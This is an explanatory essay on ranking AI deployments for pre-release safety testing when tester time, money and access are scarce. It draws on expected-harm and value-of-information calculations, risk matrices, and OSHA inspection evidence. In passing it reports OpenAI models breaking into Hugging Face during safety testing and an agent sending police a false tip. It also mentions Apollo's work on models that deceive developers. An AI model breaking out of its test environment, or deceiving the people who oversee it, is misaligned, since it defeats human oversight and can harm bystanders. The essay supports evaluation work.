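# Choosing which AI deployments to safety-test first when testing capacity is limited and most users are unknown

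## What is being rationed, and why is there too little of it?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its own staff and sometimes a few outside groups test it for dangerous abilities and for weak points in its safeguards. The work is largely voluntary. It takes rare skills, and it has become more expensive now that models can carry out long tasks by themselves. Companies release models and products faster than anyone can examine them in depth, so testers have to choose which releases get a close look, a quick look or none, without knowing who most of the users will be.

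In the summer of 2026, an outside tester might receive a model a few days before launch. Some testers said they used to get weeks. The tester might have to share a single API (application programming interface, the channel by which programs send requests to a model) with other testing groups, and it would stop answering once they had used up a quota. Rival companies would have launches coming too. These details come from testers' accounts in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026.

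Apollo Research, a company that tests whether models deceive their developers, had run into the same problem in January 2026. It received a first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to take a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* includes this case in a list that miclchen compiled from public documents with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked.

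### Deployments, tests and testers

A deployment is a particular release of an AI model or product to a set of users. Examples include launching a chatbot, adding a feature, giving programmers access, and publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then download and run. Use by the developer's own staff is also a deployment, and often comes first. OpenAI had put GPT-5 into broad internal use before outside testers finished with it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). One model can also have several deployments. Claude Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and testing how well those safeguards hold provides little information about a version without them.

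An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Red-teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the fault. GPT-5 went through both. METR, an independent testing group, spent three weeks measuring capabilities such as the model's ability to automate AI research, and the red team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had more than 70 experts try to make it fail. Evaluation capacity is the staff time, computing power, model access and calendar time that this work uses.

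Developers do most of this testing themselves. Some also hire outside groups such as METR, Apollo or the biosecurity specialists SecureBio, under contracts that usually restrict what the group may publish. Governments have their own testing institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Outside testing is uneven across developers. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed eight developers in late 2025, it found no mention of outside testing for the models it checked from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

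### How little there is

Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of large-scale risks. Few of the testing windows that miclchen could document were close to that long.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Documented window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
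| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing windows of about a week appear to have been common since at least 2024, and these dates do not show a steady decline from weeks to days. METR had under a week with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. Many companies disclose no duration at all, though Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its longest-serving outside tester had more than three weeks, and xAI told it that its own had more than five. The testers who spoke to Axios may well be right about their own experience.

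Government testers have grown from a small base. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the 2025 budget settlement for the institute's parent department set aside £240 million for it. HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in October 2026 in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), reported that it had tested more than 30 models in about two years, which is a little over one a month.

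CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This count of evaluations is hard to compare with the earlier count of models, and neither shows how deep the testing went. On the same day, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, which increased its workload. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It also reported that the center had lost two directors since April and stopped publishing its research.

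The think tank IFP puts the center's money for the 2026 financial year nearer $15 million, because it counts a federal loan. It estimates that the tasks the Trump administration's AI plan assigns to the center would cost $84 million a year. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget and based the estimate partly on conversations with evaluation organisations, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But the actual budget also falls well short of the $26 million IFP estimated for a center that ran only basic evaluations and covered few secondary tasks.

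Tests have become expensive, especially tests of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine tests, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That paid for one pass per model and test, which is weak evidence because agents' results vary from run to run. On a test called τ-bench, performance could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured as consistency over eight runs. Eight passes would raise the leaderboard's bill to about $320,000. A single evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. These sums are small for a company that spends $50 million or more training a model, but large for a university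 group.

### What money can and cannot relieve

Money relieves a shortage of computing more directly than it relieves the other shortages. A tester with a bigger budget can run a test more times, and some methods get similar answers from fewer runs, though they save much less on agents than on older question-and-answer tests. Some purchases are still awkward. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test built on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

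Money relieves the shortage of skilled people more slowly. IFP estimates that a technical hire paid at the top of the ordinary federal scale costs the US government about $350,000 a year in total, and that senior researchers would need more than the scale allows. At that rate, $15 million pays for about 43 people for a year and leaves nothing for computing. The outside groups are small as well. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security professional quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the internal documents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo's team at OpenAI is also six people, for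 four months, under an agreement signed in November.

Developers run short of staff too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that every outside evaluation takes up the time of company staff, who have to set up secure connections, handle confidential documents and answer questions. A company may have nobody with experience of this work, or the people who have it may be busy with the launch.

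A large budget helps least with access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK institute a chance to test it first, though similar US organisations had one. Press reports that month said the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October that, according to the British AI minister, the institute was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the minister did not name all the models. The institute's funding did not change during this period.

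Testers' access to a model also varies. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where a tester can only send requests and read the answers, from grey-box access to some of the model's internal signals and white-box access to all of them, with the right to retrain the model. With shallow access, testers are more likely to get a false negative, where they miss a dangerous ability the model has. Filters can hide a model's abilities, as they did from independent testers of Claude Fable 5 even after its public release. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's screening programs refused some of the testers' prompts and passed others to a weaker model, so some results did not measure Fable 5 at all.

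Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks the other shortages mostly arise because companies open their models voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. He describes the short windows, capped connections and expensive tests as all "downstream of this problem". That seems right for the windows and caps, which the company sets, but less so for cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard needed no special permission to test models already on sale, yet its team has paused new evaluations while working out how to make the results reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI have opened up access this autumn, and the number of people has become the next limit there.

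Calendar time is the hardest resource to buy more of. Extra staff can run tests in parallel, but they can't design follow-up experiments until they see the first results, and they have to fix and rerun faulty tests. A daily limit on runs makes the number of days matter even more. By the leaderboard's figures, one pass through its nine tests takes about 2,400 runs per model, and eight passes take about 19,300. If a company allows a tester 1,000 runs a day, regardless of budget, three working days are enough for one pass and twenty are enough for eight.

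Testers could instead start earlier, while the model is still in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this and has a strong main example. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, well before any check of a finished version could have caught the problem. But the version in training may differ from the one the public gets, so testers have to repeat some of the work near launch, when they have the least time.

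### The people nobody can name

Testers seldom have a list of the people a deployment will reach. An unidentified user is someone who will use a deployment or be affected by it, but whom nobody can name when testers decide what to examine. There are four kinds of unidentified user, and developers can learn much more about some than about others.

Anonymous account holders sign up directly with the developer. The developer learns little about their age, health or purpose from an email address and a payment card, but it can see what they ask. Anthropic, for example, required every user of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

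Customers of businesses that build on a model are a step further removed from its developer. Miriam Vogel, head of the organisation EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy it. Public bodies also deploy AI. The British tax authority's AI assistant supported about 6.3 million customer interactions in 2025-26, according to HM Treasury. A developer that supplies the model for a service like this has the public body in its customer records, but not the taxpayers who use the service.

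Developers cannot see who is running downloaded copies of their models or what they do with them. These users can alter a model and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A dangerous skill that testers find today in a model available only through a company's API may therefore be available on private machines within a year.

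Bystanders never use the AI system themselves. Patients are bystanders when NHS clinicians use AI to help analyse their chest X-rays, which happens more than 210,000 times a month. Other bystanders don't know that an AI system is involved. For example, the Associated Press mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

### Which deployment, which risk, what depth

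A tester who cannot examine everything must choose which deployment to test, which risk to look for and how deeply to investigate, and each choice limits the others. SecureBio spent its eight days with GPT-5.5 on biology, and biology tests do not show whether a model can hack into a bank. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with little background information might be enough for a minor update, while a model whose abilities jump sharply might require white-box access and the developer's full documentation. Testing at that depth takes a lot of work, and the staff who do it are not available for the next company's launch.

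## How can deployments be ranked for testing?

The most obvious way to rank deployments is by expected harm. For each possible failure, a tester estimates how bad it would be for each person it hits, how likely it is and how many people it would hit, and then multiplies the three numbers:

expected harm = severity × likelihood × number affected

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a budgeting app has a fault that would cost 20,000 customers £50 each. The expected harm is £100,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a hospital's triage tool would send home 40 patients with an illness that would cost each of them £100,000. The expected harm is £40,000, so the budgeting app ranks higher. Some people would reverse the order because they think grave injuries should come before small losses, and calculating expected harm can't establish whether they are right.

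Insurers use nearly the same formula. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains how an insurer might price cover for AI agents, starting from severity × probability × usage. The insurer would estimate severity partly from the cost of past incidents, including ones without AI, since a data breach costs much the same whether or not AI caused it. It would also use red-teaming, which shows how bad a failure can get under attack. To estimate probability, it would run evaluations that simulate ordinary use and count the failures. To measure usage, it would ideally count the requests each customer sends to the model. Company size and revenue are the usual substitutes, but they don't distinguish a firm that occasionally summarises documents from one that runs fleets of customer-service agents.

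Usage doesn't measure how many people use a deployment, because one person who sends a thousand requests adds as much to it as a thousand people who send one each. Counting the people is itself difficult.

An insurer would also charge extra for accumulation risk, the chance that a single cause produces losses for many customers at once. Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty model could cause problems in many products. A tester who scores each product separately would underestimate this risk. It makes more sense to list the shared fault once and count the users of all the affected products together.

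Much of what the insurers want to put into the formula comes from testing, so someone still deciding what to test has to start from rougher evidence. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests early indicators for models without a prior risk estimate: the training data, the development techniques, and the nature and scale of the release, including whether the weights are open and how many people might use the model.

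### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, instead of multiplying the two. Staff put each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the risk's priority, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

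Risk matrices are quick to use and don't need exact numbers, but they can put risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might divide likelihood and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, into three equal bands. A flaw with a likelihood of 0.30 and a severity of 0.98 has an expected harm of 0.29, while a flaw with 0.35 for both has an expected harm of 0.12. Under the usual colouring, the larger risk is green because its likelihood falls in the lowest band, and the smaller one is yellow. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and collects examples of it, including one about fuel leaks.

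Recolouring the matrix doesn't help much. The risk analyst Tony Cox proposed three modest conditions for a sensible matrix. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A small rise in likelihood and severity shouldn't take a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the extremes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his proof that only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets all three conditions. It has green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner and yellow everywhere else. This is the scheme that misorders the two flaws above. Risks of equal size lie along curves, but the cells have straight sides, so some cells always contain both larger and smaller risks.

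Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also found that matrices can do worse than chance when more severe risks tend to be less likely.

For example, suppose a two-by-two grid splits likelihood and severity at 0.5, and each risk's two scores add up to 0.75. A frequent nuisance with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 gets a medium rating because its likelihood is above 0.5. A flaw with scores of 0.40 and 0.35 gets a low rating, though its expected harm is more than twice as large. Every low-rated risk in this set has a higher expected harm than every medium-rated one, so a manager would do better choosing at random.

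AI harms may well follow that pattern. *LLM Harms* (2025) contrasts a medical chatbot that gives fatal advice once with the many students who use ChatGPT for homework and learn less. It didn't measure how often either harm occurs, so it doesn't show how badly a matrix would perform on real AI deployments. A matrix that meets Cox's conditions can still separate the largest risks from the smallest, but even rough numbers are better for ranking the risks in between.

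### When a test is worth its time

A tester with good estimates of expected harm would know which deployments are dangerous, but not where testing would help. In medicine, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if the result is likely to influence what happens to the patient. Economists use the term "value of information" for how much a decision is expected to improve from learning a test's result first.

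We can calculate this value from three numbers. Let q be the chance that a deployment has a serious flaw, H the harm if the developer releases it unfixed, and F the loss from fixing or delaying it. F includes the engineers' time and the benefits that users miss while they wait, measured in the same units as H. We assume that the fix works and that F is less than H.

Without a test, the developer can release the product as it is, with an expected cost of qH, or fix it as a precaution, which costs F. A sensible developer picks the cheaper option, so the expected cost is min(qH, F), the smaller of the two. A perfect test would show whether the flaw is there. The developer would then pay F only when it is, for an average cost of qF. The difference is what the test is worth:

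value of a perfect test = min(qH, F) − qF

The test's value depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the product, the test prevents harm and is worth q(H − F). If the developer would have fixed the product anyway, the test avoids a needless fix and is worth (1 − q)F.

Here is an invented example. A team has five tester-weeks and four deployments to consider, with harm and cost in the same arbitrary units.

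| Deployment | q | H | F | Weeks to test | Expected harm (qH) | Value of test | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot update | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 90 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Payment agent | 0.2 | 60 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Teen companion app | 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Document search | 0.02 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The chatbot has by far the largest expected harm, but testing it is worth only 1 unit. The developer is already 90% sure that the flaw is there and should fix it straight away, because a fix costs 10 units and the expected harm is 90. The team can then spend its five weeks testing the companion app and the payment agent, which the developer would otherwise fix, probably unnecessarily. Document search can be released untested because its expected harm is so low.

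The total expected cost of this plan is 13.1 units. If the team instead tested in order of expected harm, it would spend two weeks on the chatbot and no longer have the four weeks the payment agent needs. It could still test the app and document search, but the total cost would be 19.9. If the developer tested nothing but made sensible decisions, the cost would be 23.2, and if it released everything unchanged, the cost would be 108.2. Most of the saving in this example comes from acting on what the developer already believes, and testing adds a smaller amount.

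Ranking by value per week is convenient, but it can lead to a poor choice when a single test takes up much of the available time. If the team had four weeks instead of five, it would pick the companion app first and again have too little time left for the payment agent. Testing only the agent would give a value of 8 instead of about 3.3. With a short list, the team can compare the possible combinations directly.

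Some recent work on AI purchasing uses the same reasoning. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) examines a business that divides its requests among several models. With better information about the models' quality, spending under the best plan rose from $3,109 to $4,386 per million requests, because the business could tell which of the more expensive models were worth the money. The information would have been worth nothing if it hadn't changed the plan. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit and examines what a particular trial with a particular number of cases could show. For example, a shadow run reveals an AI system's errors but not its benefits, so a company shouldn't pay for one to learn about benefits, though it might still want one to learn about risk.

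Counting the flaws that testers find is a poor substitute for this calculation. A test of the chatbot would find something nine times out of ten, which would make the team look productive. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) describes a similar temptation at the US tax agency, which audits many low-income people because their errors are easy to prove. If the agency audited ten people with incomes above $10 million, nine audits might find nothing and the tenth might bring in $500,000.

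### If nobody will fix it without proof

The chatbot ranks lower only because its developer is willing to fix it without proof of a flaw. An outside tester may face a company that will launch on schedule unless it is shown a flaw. The cost without a test is then qH, even when a precautionary fix would cost less. The value of a perfect test is therefore q(H − F) for every deployment.

That changes the order. The chatbot test is now worth 81 units, or 40.5 per week, so the tester should start with it. The companion app comes next at 5.1 per week, followed by the payment agent at 2.5 and document search at 0.16.

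Two testers could therefore agree on every number in the table and still be right to choose different deployments to test first. A safety team that can hold back a launch gets the most from testing the cases it is unsure about, but a tester that can influence decisions only through its evidence may have to prove what everyone already suspects. This is wasteful, and it suggests that a power to require fixes on reasonable suspicion would free up some testing capacity.

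### Misses and false alarms

Real tests make mistakes. Let m be the share of serious flaws that a test misses, and a the share of sound products for which it raises a false alarm. If the developer follows the result, there are three costs to subtract:

value of an imperfect test = min(qH, F) − [q(1 − m)F + qmH + (1 − q)aF]

The terms in brackets are the cost of fixing the flaws that the test catches, the harm from the flaws it misses, and the cost of needless fixes after false alarms. If the result is negative, the developer would do better to ignore the test, so the test's value is zero.

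Suppose the tests in the example miss one flaw in ten and raise a false alarm for one sound product in ten. The value of testing the payment agent falls from 8 to 6.2, and that of testing the companion app falls from 2.1 to about 1.4. The other two tests become worthless. For document search, the loss from false alarms exceeds the harm the test would prevent. For the chatbot, each missed flaw leads the developer to release a product that does 100 units of harm. Even with no false alarms, a miss rate of just over 1% reduces the value of the chatbot test to zero.

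Charnock and colleagues warn that shallow access makes misses more likely. If poor access raised the miss rate for the payment agent from 10% to 30%, the value of the test would fall from 6.2 to 4.2, but the test would still take the team four weeks.

Doctors have long used a version of this calculation called the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced in the 1970s. In this model, a doctor tests a patient only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Outside that range the result wouldn't change the decision, which is to withhold treatment below the lower threshold and to treat above the upper one. If a test misses 10% of real problems and flags 10% of safe deployments, the thresholds are about 2% and 64% for the payment agent and about 1% and 50% for the chatbot. The chatbot's probability of a problem is 90%, well above its upper threshold, so the developer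 should act without testing it.

Severity lowers both the threshold for testing and the threshold for treating without a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that gave clinicians hypothetical tuberculosis patients who also had HIV. For a stable hospital patient with possible lung tuberculosis, the clinicians' choices implied testing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%, and above it their choices implied treating without waiting for a test. As with the chatbot, a doctor should sometimes act on the most severe cases without stopping to test.

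These thresholds don't account for the resources a test uses. De Rooij and colleagues note that when testing resources are scarce, it may be better not to test a patient whose probability is barely above the lower threshold. AI testers usually have scarce resources too, so the example divides the value of each test by the weeks it takes.

### What novelty adds

Testers often feel that an unfamiliar kind of AI system should be tested first. There is good reason for this, because earlier results are little help in estimating q for such a system, so nobody has a good estimate of it. This doesn't mean that new systems do more harm, and a new system may be harmless.

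Two payment agents each have a q of 0.2, an H of 60 and an F of 10. The first has a familiar design. The developer has released many agents like it, and about a fifth of them had the flaw. The second has a new design. If it behaves like older software, the chance of a flaw is 2%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 38%. The developer thinks these are equally likely, so its average estimate is also 20%.

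A perfect test is worth 8 units for either agent, because the formula uses only the average chance of a flaw. But suppose a short study could show how the new design behaves without revealing whether this agent has the flaw. If the study put the chance of a flaw at 2%, the developer would release the agent at an expected cost of 1.2, and if it put the chance at 38%, the developer would fix the agent for 10. The average cost is 5.6, compared with 10 without the study, so the study is worth 4.4. A similar study of the familiar agent would be worth nothing, because the developer has nothing more to learn about that kind of product.

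Familiarity can also push q close to 0 or 1. A perfect test is worth most when q equals F/H, where releasing and fixing have the same expected loss, and its value falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. For a new version of a system that has passed many similar tests, q will often be close to 0.

A tester should therefore account for novelty when estimating q and when judging how far a test could change that estimate. Adding extra points to H for novelty would exaggerate the danger of anything unusual. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* allows for this by asking evaluators to consider their confidence in a risk estimate as well as the estimate itself.

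*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar idea to the scenarios within a test of AI agents. Each scenario has a fixed score for how serious a failure would be, while its estimated chance of failure changes as results come in. The method uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing a plausible failure rate at random for each scenario and using the draws to choose the next trial. A scenario with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be tested. The method's advantage was largest when the testing budget was small. The method depends on the severity scores, so a wrong score could lead it to neglect serious scenarios repeatedly.

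### The order of costly searches

Testers often learn something from one test before they choose the next, so the order can matter as well as the selection. A well-known result about this in economics comes from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), in which a person called Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each box contains an unknown prize and costs something to open. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but she keeps only the best prize.

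Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price. This is the prize Pandora would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between stopping and opening that one box. If there is no waiting time, the reservation price z of a box with prize x and opening cost c is the number that satisfies

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize would exceed z, counting zero when it doesn't. Pandora opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops when she holds a prize larger than the reservation price of every closed box.

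The option worth most on its own is not always the best one to investigate first. In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make something. Research on the alpha process costs 15 and takes one period, and the process will save either 100 or 55, with equal odds. Research on the omega process costs 20 and takes two periods, and the process has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the company should research omega first, because a success would end the search and a failure would still leave alpha available. Omega's reservation price is therefore higher, at about 58 against about 56 for alpha. The gain is small, since starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9.

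Weitzman's rule fits some red-teaming quite well. If any serious flaw is enough to stop a launch, every success has the same reward, and the rule is to start with the attack that has the highest chance of success per day of work. Suppose one attack takes three days and has a 30% chance of working, and another takes one day and has a 15% chance. A team that starts with the one-day attack will spend 3.55 days on average, compared with 3.7 days if it starts with the three-day attack.

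The rule fits the choice among deployments less well. Pandora benefits only from her best prize, but a tester benefits from finding flaws in each of several products. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) points out that Weitzman's model leaves out the large class of problems where every prize counts. The rule also assumes that Pandora can keep opening boxes for as long as it is worth the cost. Weitzman warned that it may give the wrong order when she can open only a limited number, and a tester with five weeks has a similar limit. If the company in his example could research just one process, it should choose alpha.

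Pandora must also open a box before she can take what is inside, but a developer can release or fix a product without testing it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied searches in which a person may take a box without opening it, and found that this option can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop.

Finally, Weitzman assumed that the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. This assumption fails for two products built on the same model, because a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other more likely. Weitzman thought that, other things being equal, starting with a box that has a lot in common with the rest was probably better, but he had no simple rule for it. This gives testers a reason to examine a widely used model before the products built on it.

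### Evidence from workplace inspections

No AI tester seems to have compared two ranking methods by the harm that occurred under each. The best field evidence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which has a similar shortage of inspection capacity. OSHA and the state agencies it works with inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee.

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme to inspect workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and made a list of about 3,500 with the highest rates, plus a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest. A local office that couldn't inspect its whole list entered the number of inspections it could manage into OSHA's software, which chose the workplaces at random. Researchers could therefore compare workplaces that OSHA chose with similar ones that it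 didn't.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They valued this at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times its cost to OSHA.

The size of the effect is less certain than those figures suggest. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, reports that the team's pre-specified analysis found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over about four years. This 4% fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures calls the estimate conservative because it doesn't account for inspectors' later visits to 24% of the comparison group. Even with 0.8 fewer injuries, each inspection would be worth about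 $42,000, roughly twelve times its cost. Inspections probably helped, but the published figure may be too high.

The team then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had made the same number of visits to different workplaces. OSHA had chosen workplaces by their injury rates in a single year, two years earlier. If it had instead chosen those with the most injuries over a longer period, it would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries. Using a machine-learning forecast of future injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and using a forecast of how much an inspection would reduce injuries would have prevented 2.2 times as many. These are estimates from past data, and OSHA didn't try the new rules. But the gains were similar when Johnson and colleagues used only the data that OSHA would have had at the time.

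In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the three researchers stress that inspections may not do the most good at the workplaces with the worst records, which is the argument for ranking by the value of a test. Their results support this argument only weakly, because forecasting the benefit of a visit did only slightly better than forecasting injuries. Nearly all the gain came from a better estimate of the danger, and most of that came from looking at a longer record. A longer record helps because, as Conversable Economist explains, a workplace with one terrible year in twenty can top the list just after it has fixed the problem.

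The study suggests that an AI tester with a decent record of past failures might get most of the benefit from a rule that anyone can understand. But it can't show how much expected harm and test value differ for AI. In the study, OSHA inspections lead employers to make repairs, so there is no equivalent of the chatbot that the developer fixes without a test. AI deployments also change much faster than factories, and testers will rarely have a four-year record of a product's failures.

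### Working with guesses

One objection is that q, H and F are guesses, and a table of invented numbers could make an arbitrary choice look scientific. Bengio and colleagues list measuring severity and prevalence among the gaps in the evidence on emerging AI risks.

One way to deal with uncertain guesses is to change them and see whether the choice changes too, which is known as sensitivity analysis. In the example, the payment agent belongs in the five-week plan whenever its q is between about 2% and 88%, if the other numbers stay the same and the test is perfect, so the team doesn't need to argue about whether the true figure is 15% or 30%. It doesn't need a precise H for the chatbot either. Doubling the harm to 200 would double the expected harm, but the test would still be worth 1 unit, because the developer would still fix the chatbot first.

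The guesses for the chatbot's q and F matter more, and a few hours spent checking them would be more useful than a long debate about H. If q were 0.15 instead of 0.9, testing the chatbot would be worth 8.5 units, and the team should drop the payment agent to make room for it. An F of 80 instead of 10 would also put the chatbot into the plan. The biggest change in the ranking came from asking whether the developer would fix a product without proof, which isn't a numerical estimate.

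A ranking made without numbers still relies on guesses. In one of the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, health professionals in Rwanda said they would start treatment when the probability of disease reached about 52.5%. When researchers calculated the threshold from the same people's estimates of harms and benefits, they got 2.8%, or 11.9% once they included cost and the regret of treating someone wrongly. The calculation may have missed things the professionals cared about, but a gap that large is worth knowing about, and nobody would have found it without asking for the estimates.

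A team can also choose some tests at random. If it always follows its ranking, it learns only about the products it ranks highly. If it wrongly believes that document-search tools are safe, it will never test one and never discover the mistake. In the example, giving the companion app's week to document search would lose about 1.9 units of expected value. A team that tests many deployments could accept that loss occasionally to check its ranking. Similarly, without OSHA's random choices, Johnson and colleagues couldn't have measured what inspections achieved or designed a better rule.

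Random tests also make the system harder to game. If testers rely on what developers report, a developer can avoid attention by reporting little. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* criticised OSHA for choosing its planned visits solely by employers' reported injury rates. OSHA was partly protected because it audited the records of a random sample of employers and fined those who misreported. Each year it also added some workplaces to its list because they had reported very low rates or hadn't replied to its survey. Earlier audits had found little misreporting to the survey, though other research suggests that employers leave some injuries out of government surveys.

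How much the threat of an inspection changes behaviour is less clear. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's list. Being just above it raised the chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points. Yet the rates employers reported didn't cluster just below the cutoff, as they would have if many employers had been underreporting injuries to avoid an inspection. Among workplaces that OSHA didn't inspect, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below it, so the extra threat alone doesn't seem to have made workplaces safer.

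Employers would have found it hard to aim for that line, though, because it usually moved from year to year and depended on injury rates from two years before. OSHA also didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived. AI developers are fewer and better informed, and may know exactly which test is coming. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers have less chance to game them. Keeping the choice of product unpredictable would also make gaming harder. Surprise tests are easiest on products that anyone can already buy or download, because it is hard to surprise a company when the tester needs its permission to see an unreleased model.

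## Should the gravest harms come first, and does it matter that nobody can be named?

A tester who ranks by expected harm puts the budgeting app, which might cost thousands of customers £50 each, ahead of the hospital triage tool, which might send 40 seriously ill patients home. Principle 24 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) would probably reverse that order. Under that principle, companies that can't deal with all their harms to human rights at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to put right.

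The commentary to Principle 14, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, bases severity on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people suffer it) and irremediable character (whether it is impossible to restore the victims to roughly where they were before). Severity in this wider sense covers everything in the expected-harm formula except likelihood.

The principles give no rule for weighing scale against scope. Harm from the triage tool would be graver and harder to remedy, while the budgeting app affects far more people. A company could defend testing either one first, though starting with the triage tool seems closer to the principle's purpose.

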